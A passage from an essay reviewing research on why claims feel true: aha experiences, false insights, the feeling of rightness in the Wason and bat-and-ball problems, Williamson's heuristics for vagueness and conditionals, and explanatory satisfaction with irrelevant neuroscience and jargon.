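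A second experiment, with 1,564 people, varied the timing. One group again worked on anagrams inside the claims, this time with hints, and gave an average rating of 6.94. Another group unscrambled each word separately, waited ten seconds and only then saw the claim. Their average was 5.98. Two more groups rated each claim before working on any anagram that went with it, and they averaged 5.97 and 5.90, so the delay seems to have removed the whole effect. When anagram and claim appeared together, claims averaged 7.54 with an aha and 6.60 without one. With the delay, the averages were 6.20 and 6.02, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

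### Problems with the evidence

The researchers randomly assigned people to get anagrams or to wait, but they could not assign who had an aha experience. A person's existing opinions might therefore produce both the aha and the high rating. Someone who already thinks that free will is an illusion may suddenly think of the word "illusion" on reading "Free will is a powerful". Laukkonen and colleagues found that the claims with the highest average ratings led to aha experiences at a similar rate to those with the lowest. But a comparison between claims can't rule out that each claim produced more aha experiences among the people who agreed with it.

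The delay also doesn't show whether the link between aha experiences and ratings comes from the feeling or from people's opinions about free will. People in the delay group unscrambled the word without seeing the sentence, so their opinions could not help them find it. The link would disappear in this group if opinions caused it, but it would also disappear if the feeling caused it and had faded during the delay.

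The *average* rating was about one point higher when the anagram was part of the claim. People's opinions cannot explain this, because randomly formed groups should hold much the same opinions. Something about completing the sentence made people rate it as truer. But much of the increase occurred without an aha. In the first sample, claims with an anagram but no aha averaged 0.60 points more than the control group's claims. Perhaps people rate a sentence as truer when they have spent several seconds on it or supplied the last word themselves.

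To compare each person's ratings with and without an aha, the researchers excluded anyone who had solved none or all of the anagrams, or who had reported an aha on none or all of them. This removed 247 people from the first sample and 261 from the replication. Only people who received anagrams could meet these criteria, so the exclusions removed more than a third of the anagram group and nobody from the control group. The comparison between the two groups is therefore less trustworthy than the comparison within the anagram group.

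Laukkonen and colleagues also report inconsistent sample sizes for the second experiment. The four group sizes they list add up to 559, but their analysis includes 676 people. These two numbers sum to 1,235, which is also what remains after subtracting the 329 reported exclusions from 1,564. That suggests a reporting error, but how many people were in each group is still unclear. Contrary to one prediction, the effect of an aha among correctly solved anagrams was not significantly smaller with the delay than without it.

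The experiments make it likely that solving a puzzle inside a sentence makes the sentence seem a little truer, but only plausible that the aha moment itself causes this.

### How often the feeling is right

The same data suggest that the feeling was informative about the anagram, even if it was irrelevant to the claim. In the first sample, people solved 37% of the anagrams and reported an aha on 36% of trials. Laukkonen and colleagues give the rate of correct solutions as 23% with an aha and 14% without one. These add up to 37%, so they appear to be shares of all trials, and we can calculate the other entries for 100 typical trials by subtraction.

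| | Aha | No aha | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 23 | 14 | 37 |
| Not solved | 13 | 50 | 63 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

People were therefore right on 23 of the 36 trials with an aha, or about 64%, and on 14 of the 64 trials without one, or about 22%. These figures are derived; Laukkonen and colleagues do not report them. The same calculation for the replication gives about 57% and 24%.

A reported aha triples the odds that a solution is correct, from 37:63 to 23:13. It doesn't change the odds that free will is an illusion, because the researchers scrambled the last word of every claim, and finding that word suddenly is no evidence about the claim itself.

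The threefold increase probably overstates how well the feeling of insight indicates a correct answer. People who ran out of time count as not having solved the anagram, but they had no answer to feel sure about. People also saw the completed claim before they reported whether they had felt an aha, so they already knew whether they had found the right word.

Still, other experiments suggest that sudden insights tend to be correct. In setting out the Eureka heuristic, Laukkonen and colleagues cite data from anagrams, word puzzles and degraded pictures in which 92% of solutions that came with an aha were correct. They also describe an experiment in which people squeezed a grip sensor whenever they had an aha. People unintentionally squeezed harder during more intense insights, and solutions that came with harder squeezes were more likely to be correct.

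Webb and colleagues accept that aha experiences are linked to correct answers, but doubt that we can infer much from this about aha experiences in general. Researchers have traditionally chosen problems that produce an aha when people solve them correctly. These problems will show a close link between the feeling and the right answer, but other problems might not.

It is fairly easy to design problems that produce sudden insights that are wrong. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) had 150 students study lists of ten related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solve four anagrams, one of which was a trap. After the gardening list, for example, the letters looked like a scrambled "gardener" but spelled "endanger", which differs by one letter. Students gave a wrong answer and had an aha moment on 37% of the traps,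 compared with 7% to 9% of the other anagrams.

A second experiment, run online, varied the two parts of the trap independently. The rate of false insights was 24% when people had studied a related list and the letters also resembled the tempting word. It was 12% with the list alone, 7% with the resemblance alone and 9% with neither, and these last three rates did not differ reliably. The wrong answer felt like a discovery mainly when it fitted both what people had just been thinking about and what they saw. This is roughly what the Eureka heuristic predicts, since the feeling of insight is supposed to reflect fit.

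The students could not easily have told their false insights from their true ones. On a ten-point scale of intensity, the false ones averaged 5.81 and the true ones 6.12. With a difference that small, a person who has a strong aha can learn little from its strength about whether the insight is false.

A false insight may also be hard to give up. After each puzzle, Moroshkina and colleagues showed people the correct solution and asked whether it matched their own. Occasionally, people marked a wrong answer as right. They had reported stronger aha experiences for these answers than for the wrong answers they admitted to (3.29 versus 2.44 on a seven-point scale). A few of these answers may have been near misses, or people may have read the solution carelessly. But the result may help explain why a claim can go on seeming true after a correction, which ease of reading does not explain well.

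### Whether the feeling marks a new understanding

A defender of aha experiences might say that traps are irrelevant, because the feeling is a sign of understanding. The Gestalt psychologists, who began the study of insight in the early twentieth century, held this view. They thought that a person stuck on a problem has represented it in the wrong way, and that insight comes when the person suddenly represents it differently. They called this *restructuring*, and many later researchers have treated the aha as a marker of it. If they are right, someone who suddenly sees that a claim is true has probably come to understand it better.

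In *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, Wiley and Miller (2026) tested this with 377 students and four puzzles. In one puzzle, ten coins form a triangle, and the solver has to turn it upside down by moving only three coins. Many people first think of moving the top three coins to the bottom, but the solution is to move the three corners. Students described the first move they thought of, had up to three minutes to find a solution, and then rated on a five-point scale how much it felt like an aha.

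Students whose first move was already right gave the strongest aha ratings. On the two puzzles with matchstick equations, students who began with a wrong move and then found the solution reported no more of an aha than students who never found it. If an aha marks restructuring, the students who recovered from a wrong start should have given the strongest ratings, since they had to change their view of the problem.

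Wiley and Miller conclude that people infer an aha from several cues, such as pleasure at having an answer and the ease with which it came. They acknowledge that a student might have restructured the problem while reading it, before reporting any move. This is a real gap in their argument, because they counted a first move as right only if it named all the correct pieces and no others, so students whose first move was right had more or less solved the problem by the time they described it. Recoveries were also uncommon, with only 12 on the coin puzzle.

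However, *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation* (Chandolia, Kidd and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar doubt. In the experiment, 64 students solved word puzzles and listed members of categories, such as fruits or green things. Chandolia and colleagues expected the puzzles to produce stronger aha experiences, because puzzles more often require restructuring, but found no difference. They suspect that people listing fruits also get stuck on the obvious ones and have to break free. But remembering a less obvious fruit is hardly a new understanding of fruit. An aha experience about a philosophical claim might likewise come only from finding an answer after a search.

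### Ideas with no answer key

Most of the problems in these experiments have one correct answer, and people can often check it for themselves. In *The Aha! Glow*, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) studied cases without such an answer. They reanalyzed diaries in which 53 professional writers and 45 physicists had recorded their most creative idea each evening for two weeks, noted whether it came with an aha, and rated its creativity from 1 to 7. Six months later, the participants rated the same ideas again.

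| | At the time | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, with an aha | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, without an aha | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, with an aha | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, without an aha | 3.16 | 3.80 |

When they rated their ideas again, the writers scored their aha ideas lower than before and the physicists scored theirs higher. McGuinness and colleagues attribute this to the kind of work involved, since physicists' problems usually have definite solutions, unlike writers'. But the physicists' ratings of their other ideas rose at least as much, so the gap between ideas with and without an aha is more informative. That gap shrank from 0.82 points to 0.65 among physicists and from 1.12 to 0.26 among writers. Some of the writers' decline may be statistical, since unusually high ratings tend to fall when people repeat them. Writers and physicists also differ in many ways besides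 the kind of problem they work on.

The second study gave the same 100 people both kinds of task, which avoids that last difficulty. In one, they looked for a word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". In the other, they thought of creative uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box, and two judges rated their ideas. For each person, McGuinness and colleagues measured how closely the strength of the aha tracked performance, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average was 0.59 for the word puzzles and 0.16 for the creative uses. On the creative task, each extra point of aha on a ten-point scale went with a rise of 0.27 in people's ratings of their own ideas and 0.08 in the judges' ratings.

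Part of the contrast may arise because people can check some answers quickly. Someone who thinks of "cheese" can try it with all three words in a second or two, so the aha they report may already reflect that check. There is no comparable check for a clever use of a brick or for the claim that free will is an illusion.

Many conceptual claims seem true without any search, so this account does not apply to them. Nobody has an aha moment on reading that a bachelor is unmarried. The account fits claims that a person comes to accept after some difficulty, and a few of those can be checked. A student who has a sudden insight into de Morgan's law can confirm it by going through the four combinations of true and false. Over a whole logic course, the student could count how often such feelings turned out to be right.

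There is no such count for claims about free will. Suppose a person reads that every choice has causes reaching back to before the chooser's birth, and it suddenly seems obvious that nobody is free. If the Eureka heuristic is right, the feeling reflects how well this conclusion fits the reader's other beliefs. A second reader, with different beliefs, may have an equally strong aha on reading that a free choice is one that nobody forced. Each feeling could be an accurate sign of fit, although the two readers disagree about whether anyone is free. To find out whether such feelings favor the truth, researchers would need a set of philosophical claims already sorted into true and false. Webb and colleagues rightly leave open whether the link with accuracy extends to philosophical, political and religious insights.

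Readers also cannot assume that their feelings of insight are reliable on one subject because they have been reliable on another. In the study by McGuinness and colleagues, people's feelings were a good guide on word puzzles but a poor guide to the quality of their ideas about bricks. Laukkonen and colleagues quote the mathematician John Nash explaining why he had believed that aliens were recruiting him to save the world. He said his ideas about supernatural beings had come to him in the same way as his mathematical ones, so he took them seriously. His mathematical ideas, unlike those about supernatural beings, had proofs that other people could read.

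## Mental shortcuts and the feeling of being right

Ease of processing and aha experiences can accompany almost any claim, so they explain little about why one claim seems true and a similar one doesn't. Accounts based on heuristics explain more. A *heuristic* is a quick rule of judgment that usually works but sometimes fails, such as sniffing food to check whether it is safe to eat. If psychologists know which rule someone is following, they can predict which claims will seem true to that person, including some false ones.

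### Confidence and checking

A quick answer comes with some degree of confidence, which the psychologist Valerie Thompson calls the *feeling of rightness*. Thompson and Morsanyi propose that this feeling depends on how easily the answer came to mind, and that it largely determines whether the person checks it. Ease is a poor guide to how hard a problem is, so people can feel sure of a wrong answer and never recheck it.

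In *Matching bias on the selection task*, Thompson, Evans and Campbell (2013) tested this idea with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. In a typical version, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, D, 3 and 7. Participants choose the cards they must turn over to find out whether the four cards follow this rule: if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other.

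| Card | Does the rule mention it? | Could turning it over show that the rule is false? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes, if the number is not 3 |
| D | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No, since the rule allows any letter behind a 3 |
| 7 | No | Yes, if the letter is A |

The correct choice is A and 7, but people often choose A and 3. They seem to be picking the cards that the rule mentions, a habit that psychologists call *matching*. Matching sometimes gives the right answer. If the rule said that a card with an A does *not* have a 3 on the other side, A and 3 would be correct.

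Stahl, Klauer and Erdfelder (2008) describe a study in which the preference for matching cards disappeared when the other cards carried general descriptions, such as "not a 3", instead of a specific number or letter. That makes sense if people are looking for items in the rule, because "not a 3" contains one of them.

In the experiment by Thompson and her colleagues, 104 people judged one card at a time. They gave a fast first answer, rated how right it felt, and then had as long as they liked to reconsider. Answers that fitted the matching habit came faster and felt more right than other answers. People also spent less time rethinking them and changed them less often.

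This is what Thompson's account predicts. However, the researchers did not control how confident people felt, so something else may have produced both the confidence and the lack of rethinking. For example, A is both a matching answer and a correct one, so a person who sees why A matters has good reason to be confident and move on. The account also explains only why people fail to check an answer, not why it can still seem right after they have checked it and found it wrong, as in the Monty Hall problem.

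### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball are priced at $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The problem is to find the price of the ball. Most people immediately think of ten cents. But if the ball costs *b* dollars, the bat costs *b* + 1.00, so:

*b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10

2*b* = 0.10

*b* = 0.05

The ball costs five cents and the bat costs $1.05. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

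One explanation is that people read "costs $1.00 more than the ball" as "costs $1.00" and then subtract. For a total *T* and a difference *D*, this shortcut gives *T* − *D*, exactly twice the ball's correct price of (*T* − *D*)/2. With a total of $2.60 and a difference of $2.00, the explanation predicts that people will answer 60 cents instead of 30. An account based on ease alone cannot predict a particular number.

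Feeling too sure to check does not seem to be the only reason people go wrong. In 59 studies with 72,310 participants, Meyer and Frederick (2023) looked for ways to get people to check their answers. The wrong answer often survived the reflection they prompted, and many people kept it even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it. Meyer and Frederick conclude that quick thinking often seems to override or corrupt the slower thinking that is supposed to correct it.

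Part of the reason may be that ten cents nearly meets the problem's conditions. A ten-cent ball and a one-dollar bat add up to $1.10, and they differ by 90 cents, which is close to a dollar. Someone who checks only roughly could end up more confident than before. Meyer and Frederick's appendices include tests of an "approximate checker" hypothesis along these lines.

### Quick answers that are right

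Some quick answers to the bat-and-ball problem are correct. The psychologist Wim De Neys argues that people have *logical intuitions*, fast responses that are sensitive to logic or arithmetic. He and his colleagues have compared the original problem with a version in which the bat costs $1.00, so ten cents is correct. People who answered "ten cents" to both were less confident about the original, which suggests they had some sense that something was wrong.

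In *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave people 100 problems of this kind and asked for a fast answer and then a considered one to each. Some participants learned to avoid the error, and the improvement lasted. It was as likely to come from immediate insight as from careful deliberation.

Participants who answer quickly and correctly after dozens of similar problems may not understand the arithmetic, though. They could simply have learned to subtract and then halve. This new shortcut would be just as automatic as the old one, and would fail just as badly on the version in which the bat costs $1.00. The evidence from people new to the problem is also disputed, and Meyer and Frederick reassess it in an appendix. But if De Neys is even partly right, the speed of an answer is a poor guide to whether it comes from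 a reliable process.

### Heuristics in philosophy

Williamson, who doubts that intuitions are a special kind of mental state, has applied this approach to philosophy in two books, *Suppose and Tell* (2020) and *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024). He thinks many famous paradoxes and counterexamples come from heuristics that nearly all humans share. In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, he writes that the resulting judgments "often feel primitively compelling" to people who don't know where they come from.

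One of these heuristics is that small changes don't matter. In an example from *Heuristics* (Williamson 2023), a woman is in London when a man wolf-whistles at her. She takes a step towards him and slaps him. Asked where she was when she slapped him, readers answer "in London", although a single step can take someone out of London. The answer would seem less safe if the story had placed her at the city's edge.

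The same rule makes it seem that removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap. But if that is true and 10,000 grains make a heap, then 9,999 grains do too, and after 9,999 removals a single grain is still a heap. This is the *sorites* paradox. According to Williamson, the principle is false at some step but seems true at every step, because people can't tell from the word "heap" that they are near a boundary. When a term is exact, as in "a hundred coins", people can see that it no longer applies once one coin is removed.

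Another heuristic is to add up reasons as if they were weights. Suppose someone draws a number at random from 1 to 12, and a completely reliable informant reports that it is 2, 4, 6 or 7. Three of these four numbers are even, so the report is a good reason to bet on an even number. A second reliable informant reports that it is 7, 8, 10 or 12, which by itself is an equally good reason. Adding up the two reasons would strengthen the case for the bet, but together the reports show that the number is 7, so the bet would lose.

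### Supposing A and judging C

Williamson's most detailed example is about sentences of the form "if A, then C", which philosophers call *conditionals*. He proposes that people assess them by supposing A and then judging C on that supposition. The philosopher Frank Ramsey described a similar procedure in 1929.

Suppose Mary has one of a million tickets in a lottery with a single large prize. The rule predicts how people react to three claims about her. "If Mary's ticket wins, she will get lots of money" seems true, because if we suppose she wins, she gets the prize. "If Mary's ticket wins, it will lose" seems absurd, because a winning ticket doesn't lose. "If Mary's ticket wins, she will buy a new house" seems neither true nor false to someone who knows nothing about her plans.

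It also seems to give the right probabilities. On a fair die, one of the three even numbers is a six, so the chance that *if* the die lands on an even number, it lands on six appears to be 1/3. Write P(C | A) for the probability of C given A, which is P(A and C) divided by P(A). The rule then becomes an equation:

P(if A, C) = P(C | A), whenever P(A) is greater than 0.

In 1976, the philosopher David Lewis proved that this equation cannot hold in general, given some natural assumptions. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, reviews the argument, and *Probability and triviality* sets out a short version. It assumes the following:

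- A conditional makes a claim that has a probability like any other, and this claim stays the same whatever evidence the thinker has.
- The equation holds for every rational assignment of probabilities.
- If a rational person learns something and replaces each probability with the probability given what they learned, the new assignment is also rational.
- "A and C" and "A and not C" both have a probability above 0.

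The probability of any claim is the average of its probability given C and its probability given not C, weighted by how likely C and not C are. Applied to the conditional, this gives:

P(if A, C) = P(if A, C | C) × P(C) + P(if A, C | not C) × P(not C)

Now consider a person who learns that C is true. Their new probabilities are rational, so the equation applies to them as well, and the conditional must be as probable as C given A. But C is now certain, so that probability is 1. For a person who learns that C is false, it is 0 by the same reasoning. Putting in these values gives:

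P(if A, C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not C) = P(C)

The probability of the conditional is therefore the probability of C, whatever A is. For the die, this makes it 1/6, the chance of a six, but the equation gave 1/3. The conditional can't have both probabilities, so at least one of the assumptions is false.

Williamson rejects the equation, calling it an illusion that the heuristic produces. He thinks philosophers have wasted much ingenuity on restricting the equation to escape Lewis's result. A rule with many exceptions would be too slow to be useful as a heuristic, so he expects people to follow the simple rule and get some inconsistent results.

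Others would give up a different assumption. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, argues that the proof relies on too strong an idea of what makes a constraint on degrees of belief rationally required. Some philosophers think that what a conditional states depends on the speaker's evidence. If so, the sentence makes a different claim once the speaker has learned C, and the derivation fails.

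Williamson also argues that the heuristic is inconsistent even without probabilities. A hypothesis that contradicts itself in some hidden way, such as that there is a largest prime number, entails every claim and its denial. Someone who supposes it can therefore both prove and refute any claim C, so by the heuristic they should both accept and reject "if there is a largest prime, then C". Mathematicians avoid this conflict because they record the refutation as a proof of "if there is a largest prime, then *not* C" and don't need to reject the original conditional.

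In *Suppositional Attitudes and the Reliability of Heuristics for Assessing Conditionals*, Salerno replies that such proofs depend on how Williamson understands rejecting a claim under a supposition. Salerno argues that on another natural understanding, the proofs fail and the heuristic is more reliable than Williamson thinks.

### Whether the rule really misleads people

Williamson holds that "if A, then C" is true unless A is true and C is false, which philosophers call the *material* reading. On this reading, "if Mary's ticket wins, it will lose" is almost certainly true, because her ticket almost certainly won't win. Most philosophers take such examples to refute the material reading, but Williamson argues that the sentence seems absurd because people judge it using the heuristic.

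On the material reading, a conditional is false only when A is true and C is false, so its probability is 1 − P(A) × P(not C | A). The heuristic gives P(C | A) instead, which is lower by P(not A) × P(not C | A), the size of the supposed error. Since this product cannot be negative, the heuristic never gives a conditional a higher probability than the material reading does, and Williamson regards it as erring on the side of caution. But the difference can be large when A is unlikely and C is unlikely given A. For Mary's ticket, the heuristic gives a probability of 0 and the material reading gives 0.999999.

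van Rooij, Krzyżanowska and Douven (2023), in *Williamson's Abductive Case for the Material Conditional Account*, find such errors too large and too common for a reliable heuristic. They consider a sentence to the effect that if a friend called Alice gets lost in Death Valley in July, the heat won't kill her. Very few people die of heat exposure, so on the material reading the sentence is highly probable. People reject it, and anyone who passed it on to Alice as advice would be putting her in danger. If the material reading is correct, van Rooij and his colleagues argue, people need a bias in their thinking to protect them from what the sentence means.

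This objection is convincing. Alice needs to know how likely she is to die if she gets lost, and the heuristic gives her that probability. Even if Williamson is right about the meaning of "if", she should act on the judgment the heuristic produces.

Willer, in a review of *Suppose and Tell*, makes a related objection to its method: an account of meaning should help explain how competent speakers judge sentences, but the material reading's predictions reliably conflict with their judgments. Williamson admits that speakers keep making these judgments even after reflection. Willer also notes that the book barely discusses the psychology of conditionals, although its argument depends on a psychological hypothesis.

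The psychological evidence is mixed on the hypothesis that the probability of "if A, then C" equals the probability of C given A. Many experiments have found that people's judgments fit the hypothesis, but van Rooij and his colleagues point out that most of these experiments used conditionals in which A makes C more likely. When Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues included realistic conditionals without this feature, people's answers departed significantly from the hypothesis. An example might be "if Ann owns a bicycle, the sun will rise tomorrow". Supposing that Ann owns a bicycle doesn't make anyone doubt the sunrise, yet the sentence sounds wrong. Sikorski (2022), in *Rethinking the Acceptability and Probability of Indicative Conditionals*, concludes that the evidence does not support the hypothesis well.

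Even when supposition and judgment go together, it is unclear which guides which. Nolan (2022), in *Conditionals, Supposition, and Euthyphro*, develops the opposite explanation, that people already accept certain conditionals and use them to work out what follows from a supposition. For example, a person who imagines dropping a vase would picture it smashing because they already believe that it will smash if they drop it. The reactions to Mary's lottery ticket fit either explanation.

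### Telling a good rule from a bad one

Arithmetic shows that the quick answer to the bat-and-ball problem is wrong, and counting shows that adding up reasons can mislead. Neither check relies on the heuristic or on any disputed intuition. We have no such check for judgments about conditionals. Lewis's proof shows that some attractive assumptions conflict, but not which of them to give up.

Williamson looks for a check in how people use conditionals they hear from others. In a story he adapts from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, a detector at a nuclear plant controls several warning lights. When the detector works, every light is red if the core is overheating and green if it is not. When it is broken, each light is red or green at random. One engineer sees a red light and reports, "If the detector is working, the core is overheating." Another sees a green light and reports, "If the detector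 is working, the core is not overheating." A controller who trusts both concludes that the detector is broken.

Her conclusion is correct, and it follows directly on the material reading. But the suppositional rule would not let her accept both reports, because she cannot judge, on the same supposition, that the core both is and is not overheating. Williamson infers that people have a second heuristic, accepting conditionals from trustworthy sources, and that the material reading makes the best sense of the two heuristics together.

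Van Rooij and his colleagues know of no experiments showing that people do accept both reports in such cases. Even if they do, the example supports Williamson only if the controller's reasoning seems correct. That judgment is itself an intuition about conditionals, so Williamson is using one such intuition to overrule others.

Williamson expects this. He grants that people who correct the results of one heuristic may have to rely on other heuristics, or on the same one again, and he compares this to perception. Vision is subject to many illusions, but scientists have learned to control for specific errors while still relying on it. The comparison is useful but limited. Measuring the Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler shows that they are equal, and so does folding the paper to lay one line against the other. When several methods agree and each could have given a different result, it is reasonable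 to attribute the error to the method that disagrees with them. Philosophers studying conditionals have fewer independent methods, and these do not clearly agree.

Williamson also gives a good deal of weight to simplicity. He draws on the statistical problem of *overfitting*, which the philosopher Daniel Greco explains in *Biting Bullets*. A biologist with 100 measurements of plant growth can choose a formula complicated enough to fit them all, but it will predict the next plant's growth badly because it also fits the random errors. A simpler formula that misses some measurements predicts better. Williamson thinks philosophers should likewise prefer a simple theory that conflicts with some intuitions to a complicated one that fits them all.

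Random errors scatter around the true value, so a simple curve fitted to the data can come close to it. A heuristic, however, makes everyone err in the same direction in the same cases. Philosophers cannot average out such errors, and the simplest theory that fits people's judgments may just describe the heuristic. To reject a particular judgment, they would need a separate reason to think it mistaken, and simplicity alone seems a weak reason when nearly everyone makes the judgment and stands by it on reflection.

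### Why a heuristic usually works

An explanation that names a heuristic raises the further question of why people have that habit of thought, so it is less minimal than it first appears. In the case of small changes, Williamson answers that almost every step that starts in London also ends there, and that whoever was president of a country yesterday is almost always president today. People who rechecked everything they knew at each moment would get nothing done. The heuristic is useful only because most things change slowly.

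A full explanation of why it seems that the woman is still in London must therefore include a fact about the world as well as a fact about the reader. The fact about the world partly supports the judgment, since a rule that suits the conditions in which people use it will usually be right. The support is weaker in unusual cases. The slow pace of ordinary change explains why people have the heuristic, but it gives no reason to think they can safely apply it 9,999 times in a row to a heap of sand.

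People also draw on experience when they judge conditionals. Someone who supposes that a vase falls and expects it to smash is relying on experience of how fragile things behave. The expectation is accurate because vases are fragile. If the person had grown up among unbreakable vases, the same rule would have led them to reject "if the vase falls, it will smash".

Some conditionals don't depend on experience in this way. "If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cal, then Ann is taller than Cal" seems certain to people who have never met anyone with those names. By Williamson's rule, they suppose the first part and find that the second then seems certain, so the rule correctly predicts that the whole sentence will seem certain. But this prediction relies on people already being able to tell what follows from the two comparisons.

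## Why some explanations satisfy

A reader who accepts Gettier's verdict about Smith may also accept the more general claim that nobody knows something by luck, partly because it seems to explain the verdict. Many conceptual claims persuade people this way, by making sense of something they already believed. Psychologists call the resulting feeling *explanatory satisfaction*. Unlike an aha experience, it doesn't have to come suddenly. Researchers have studied it mostly with scientific explanations, because experts can judge which of those are good.

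### Irrelevant neuroscience

People who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. A good explanation is that people find it hard to set aside their own point of view. Saying that people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves is a bad explanation, because it more or less repeats the finding. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and her colleagues tested whether such explanations seem better with an added remark about the brain that doesn't explain why people make the error, such as that scans link the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge.

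The researchers wrote a good and a bad explanation for each of 18 findings, with and without neuroscience. They asked 81 people with no special training to rate how satisfying the explanations were, from −3 to 3. Adding neuroscience raised the average rating of bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16 but hardly changed the rating of good ones (0.86 without it and 0.90 with it). It also raised the ratings of bad explanations among 22 students taking a neuroscience class. It did not raise them among 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added.

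Neuroscience may not be special in making bad explanations more satisfying. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, ranked six fields from social science down through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry to physics. They then added irrelevant material from the next field down to explanations. One question was why male anole lizards bob their heads when other males are nearby. The bad explanation was that the lizards are seeking mates and that head-bobbing is common in the mating season. The version with added chemistry also mentioned testosterone.

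The 259 participants rated explanations with lower-level material 1.26 on average and the others 1.04, on the same scale from −3 to 3. Good explanations averaged 1.76 and bad ones 0.53, so quality mattered far more. When each field was analyzed separately, the effect was statistically significant only for psychology, and in social science adding psychology lowered ratings from 1.13 to 0.90. Participants regarded psychology as more rigorous and prestigious than the social sciences, so respect for the lower-level field can't fully explain the effect.

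### Whether the effect replicates

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild effect on how people rate explanations. Its own results were mixed. Over many years, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it. In an online study, 430 people rated explanations of 18 findings, and neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise.

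The broader claim about lower-level sciences has replicated less well. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a student project that did not find the effect. The project also failed to find a significant preference for good explanations over bad ones, so it may have been too insensitive to be informative. More seriously, *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that used similar and sometimes identical materials and could not reproduce the effect. The paper suggests the effect is weaker than researchers thought and may be changing over time.

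However, Liquin and Lombrozo (2022), in *Motivated to learn*, found the effect among 525 adults, though it was only about a fifth as large as the effect of an explanation's quality. Irrelevant neuroscience probably makes weak explanations a little more satisfying to people who know little about the brain, but it is much less certain that people generally prefer lower-level explanations.

### Terms that seem to fill a gap

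Some candy gives off light when crushed. It is circular to explain this by saying that crushing candy can produce light. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, found that people were more satisfied with such an explanation when it also mentioned colliding charged leptons and electromagnetic waves. Across several circular explanations, adding jargon raised the average satisfaction rating by 0.68 points from a baseline of 2.81.

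Replacing plain words with jargon also raised satisfaction, by 0.40 points, even though people found the result harder to understand. This is a problem for accounts based on ease of processing, which would predict that harder explanations satisfy less.

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. If so, jargon should not improve an explanation that has no gap. Consistent with this, adding jargon to fuller explanations did not make them more satisfying, and substituting it for plain words made them less so. Invented words such as "dryholysis" also made circular explanations more satisfying, so people can make the assumption without knowing what the term means. When participants then tried to explain the phenomena themselves, their satisfaction with the jargon-filled versions fell by 0.42 points.

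Philosophical terms might work in the same way, although these experiments did not include any. Saying that people recognize necessary truths by "rational insight" sounds informative, but without an account of how that insight works, it may only rename the ability it is supposed to explain.

People seem to find an explanation satisfying when they feel they have learned something from it. In Liquin and Lombrozo's study, satisfaction rose with how much people thought an answer had taught them about the question, and this belief fully accounted for their preference for irrelevant lower-level details. Satisfaction was only slightly related to how accurately people later recalled a good explanation, and unrelated to how accurately they recalled a bad one. Recall is a crude measure of learning, since people can memorize what they don't understand. Still, the results suggest that satisfaction is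 about as trustworthy as people's judgments of their own learning, which are often poor.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people think they know how a zipper works until they try to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002. Participants rated their understanding of 48 things on a seven-point scale. They then explained step by step how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower than at the start. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, movie plots or how to cook pasta.

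One proposed cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how its parts produce the result. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can be a request for either. A person who knows how to pair a phone with a speaker may mistake that for knowing how the connection works. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining one thing can expose people's shallow understanding of both that thing and unrelated things.

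People can also overestimate how well they can explain concepts. In Plato's *Laches*, two experienced generals are confident that they know what courage is, but neither can give a definition that survives Socrates' questions. They may still be able to recognize a brave act. Similarly, failing to define knowledge doesn't count against the verdict about Smith. The illusion of explanatory depth is a stronger reason to distrust the feeling that one could explain a claim than to distrust the claim itself.

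### Clarity as a signal to stop

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* that feelings of this kind can be exploited. People don't have time to investigate everything, so they need a way to decide when to stop thinking about a question. Nguyen suggests that they stop when the matter feels clear. Anyone who can produce that feeling without the understanding can therefore get people to stop too early. His examples include conspiracy theories, which offer a ready explanation of almost any event, and institutional metrics that reduce a complicated value to a number.

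The experiments on jargon support the claim that people can manufacture this feeling. The evidence that it ends inquiry is more mixed. Liquin and Lombrozo cite studies in which children were less likely to repeat a question after receiving an explanation. But they found that when adults were more satisfied with an answer, they were no less curious about the original question and more curious about related ones.

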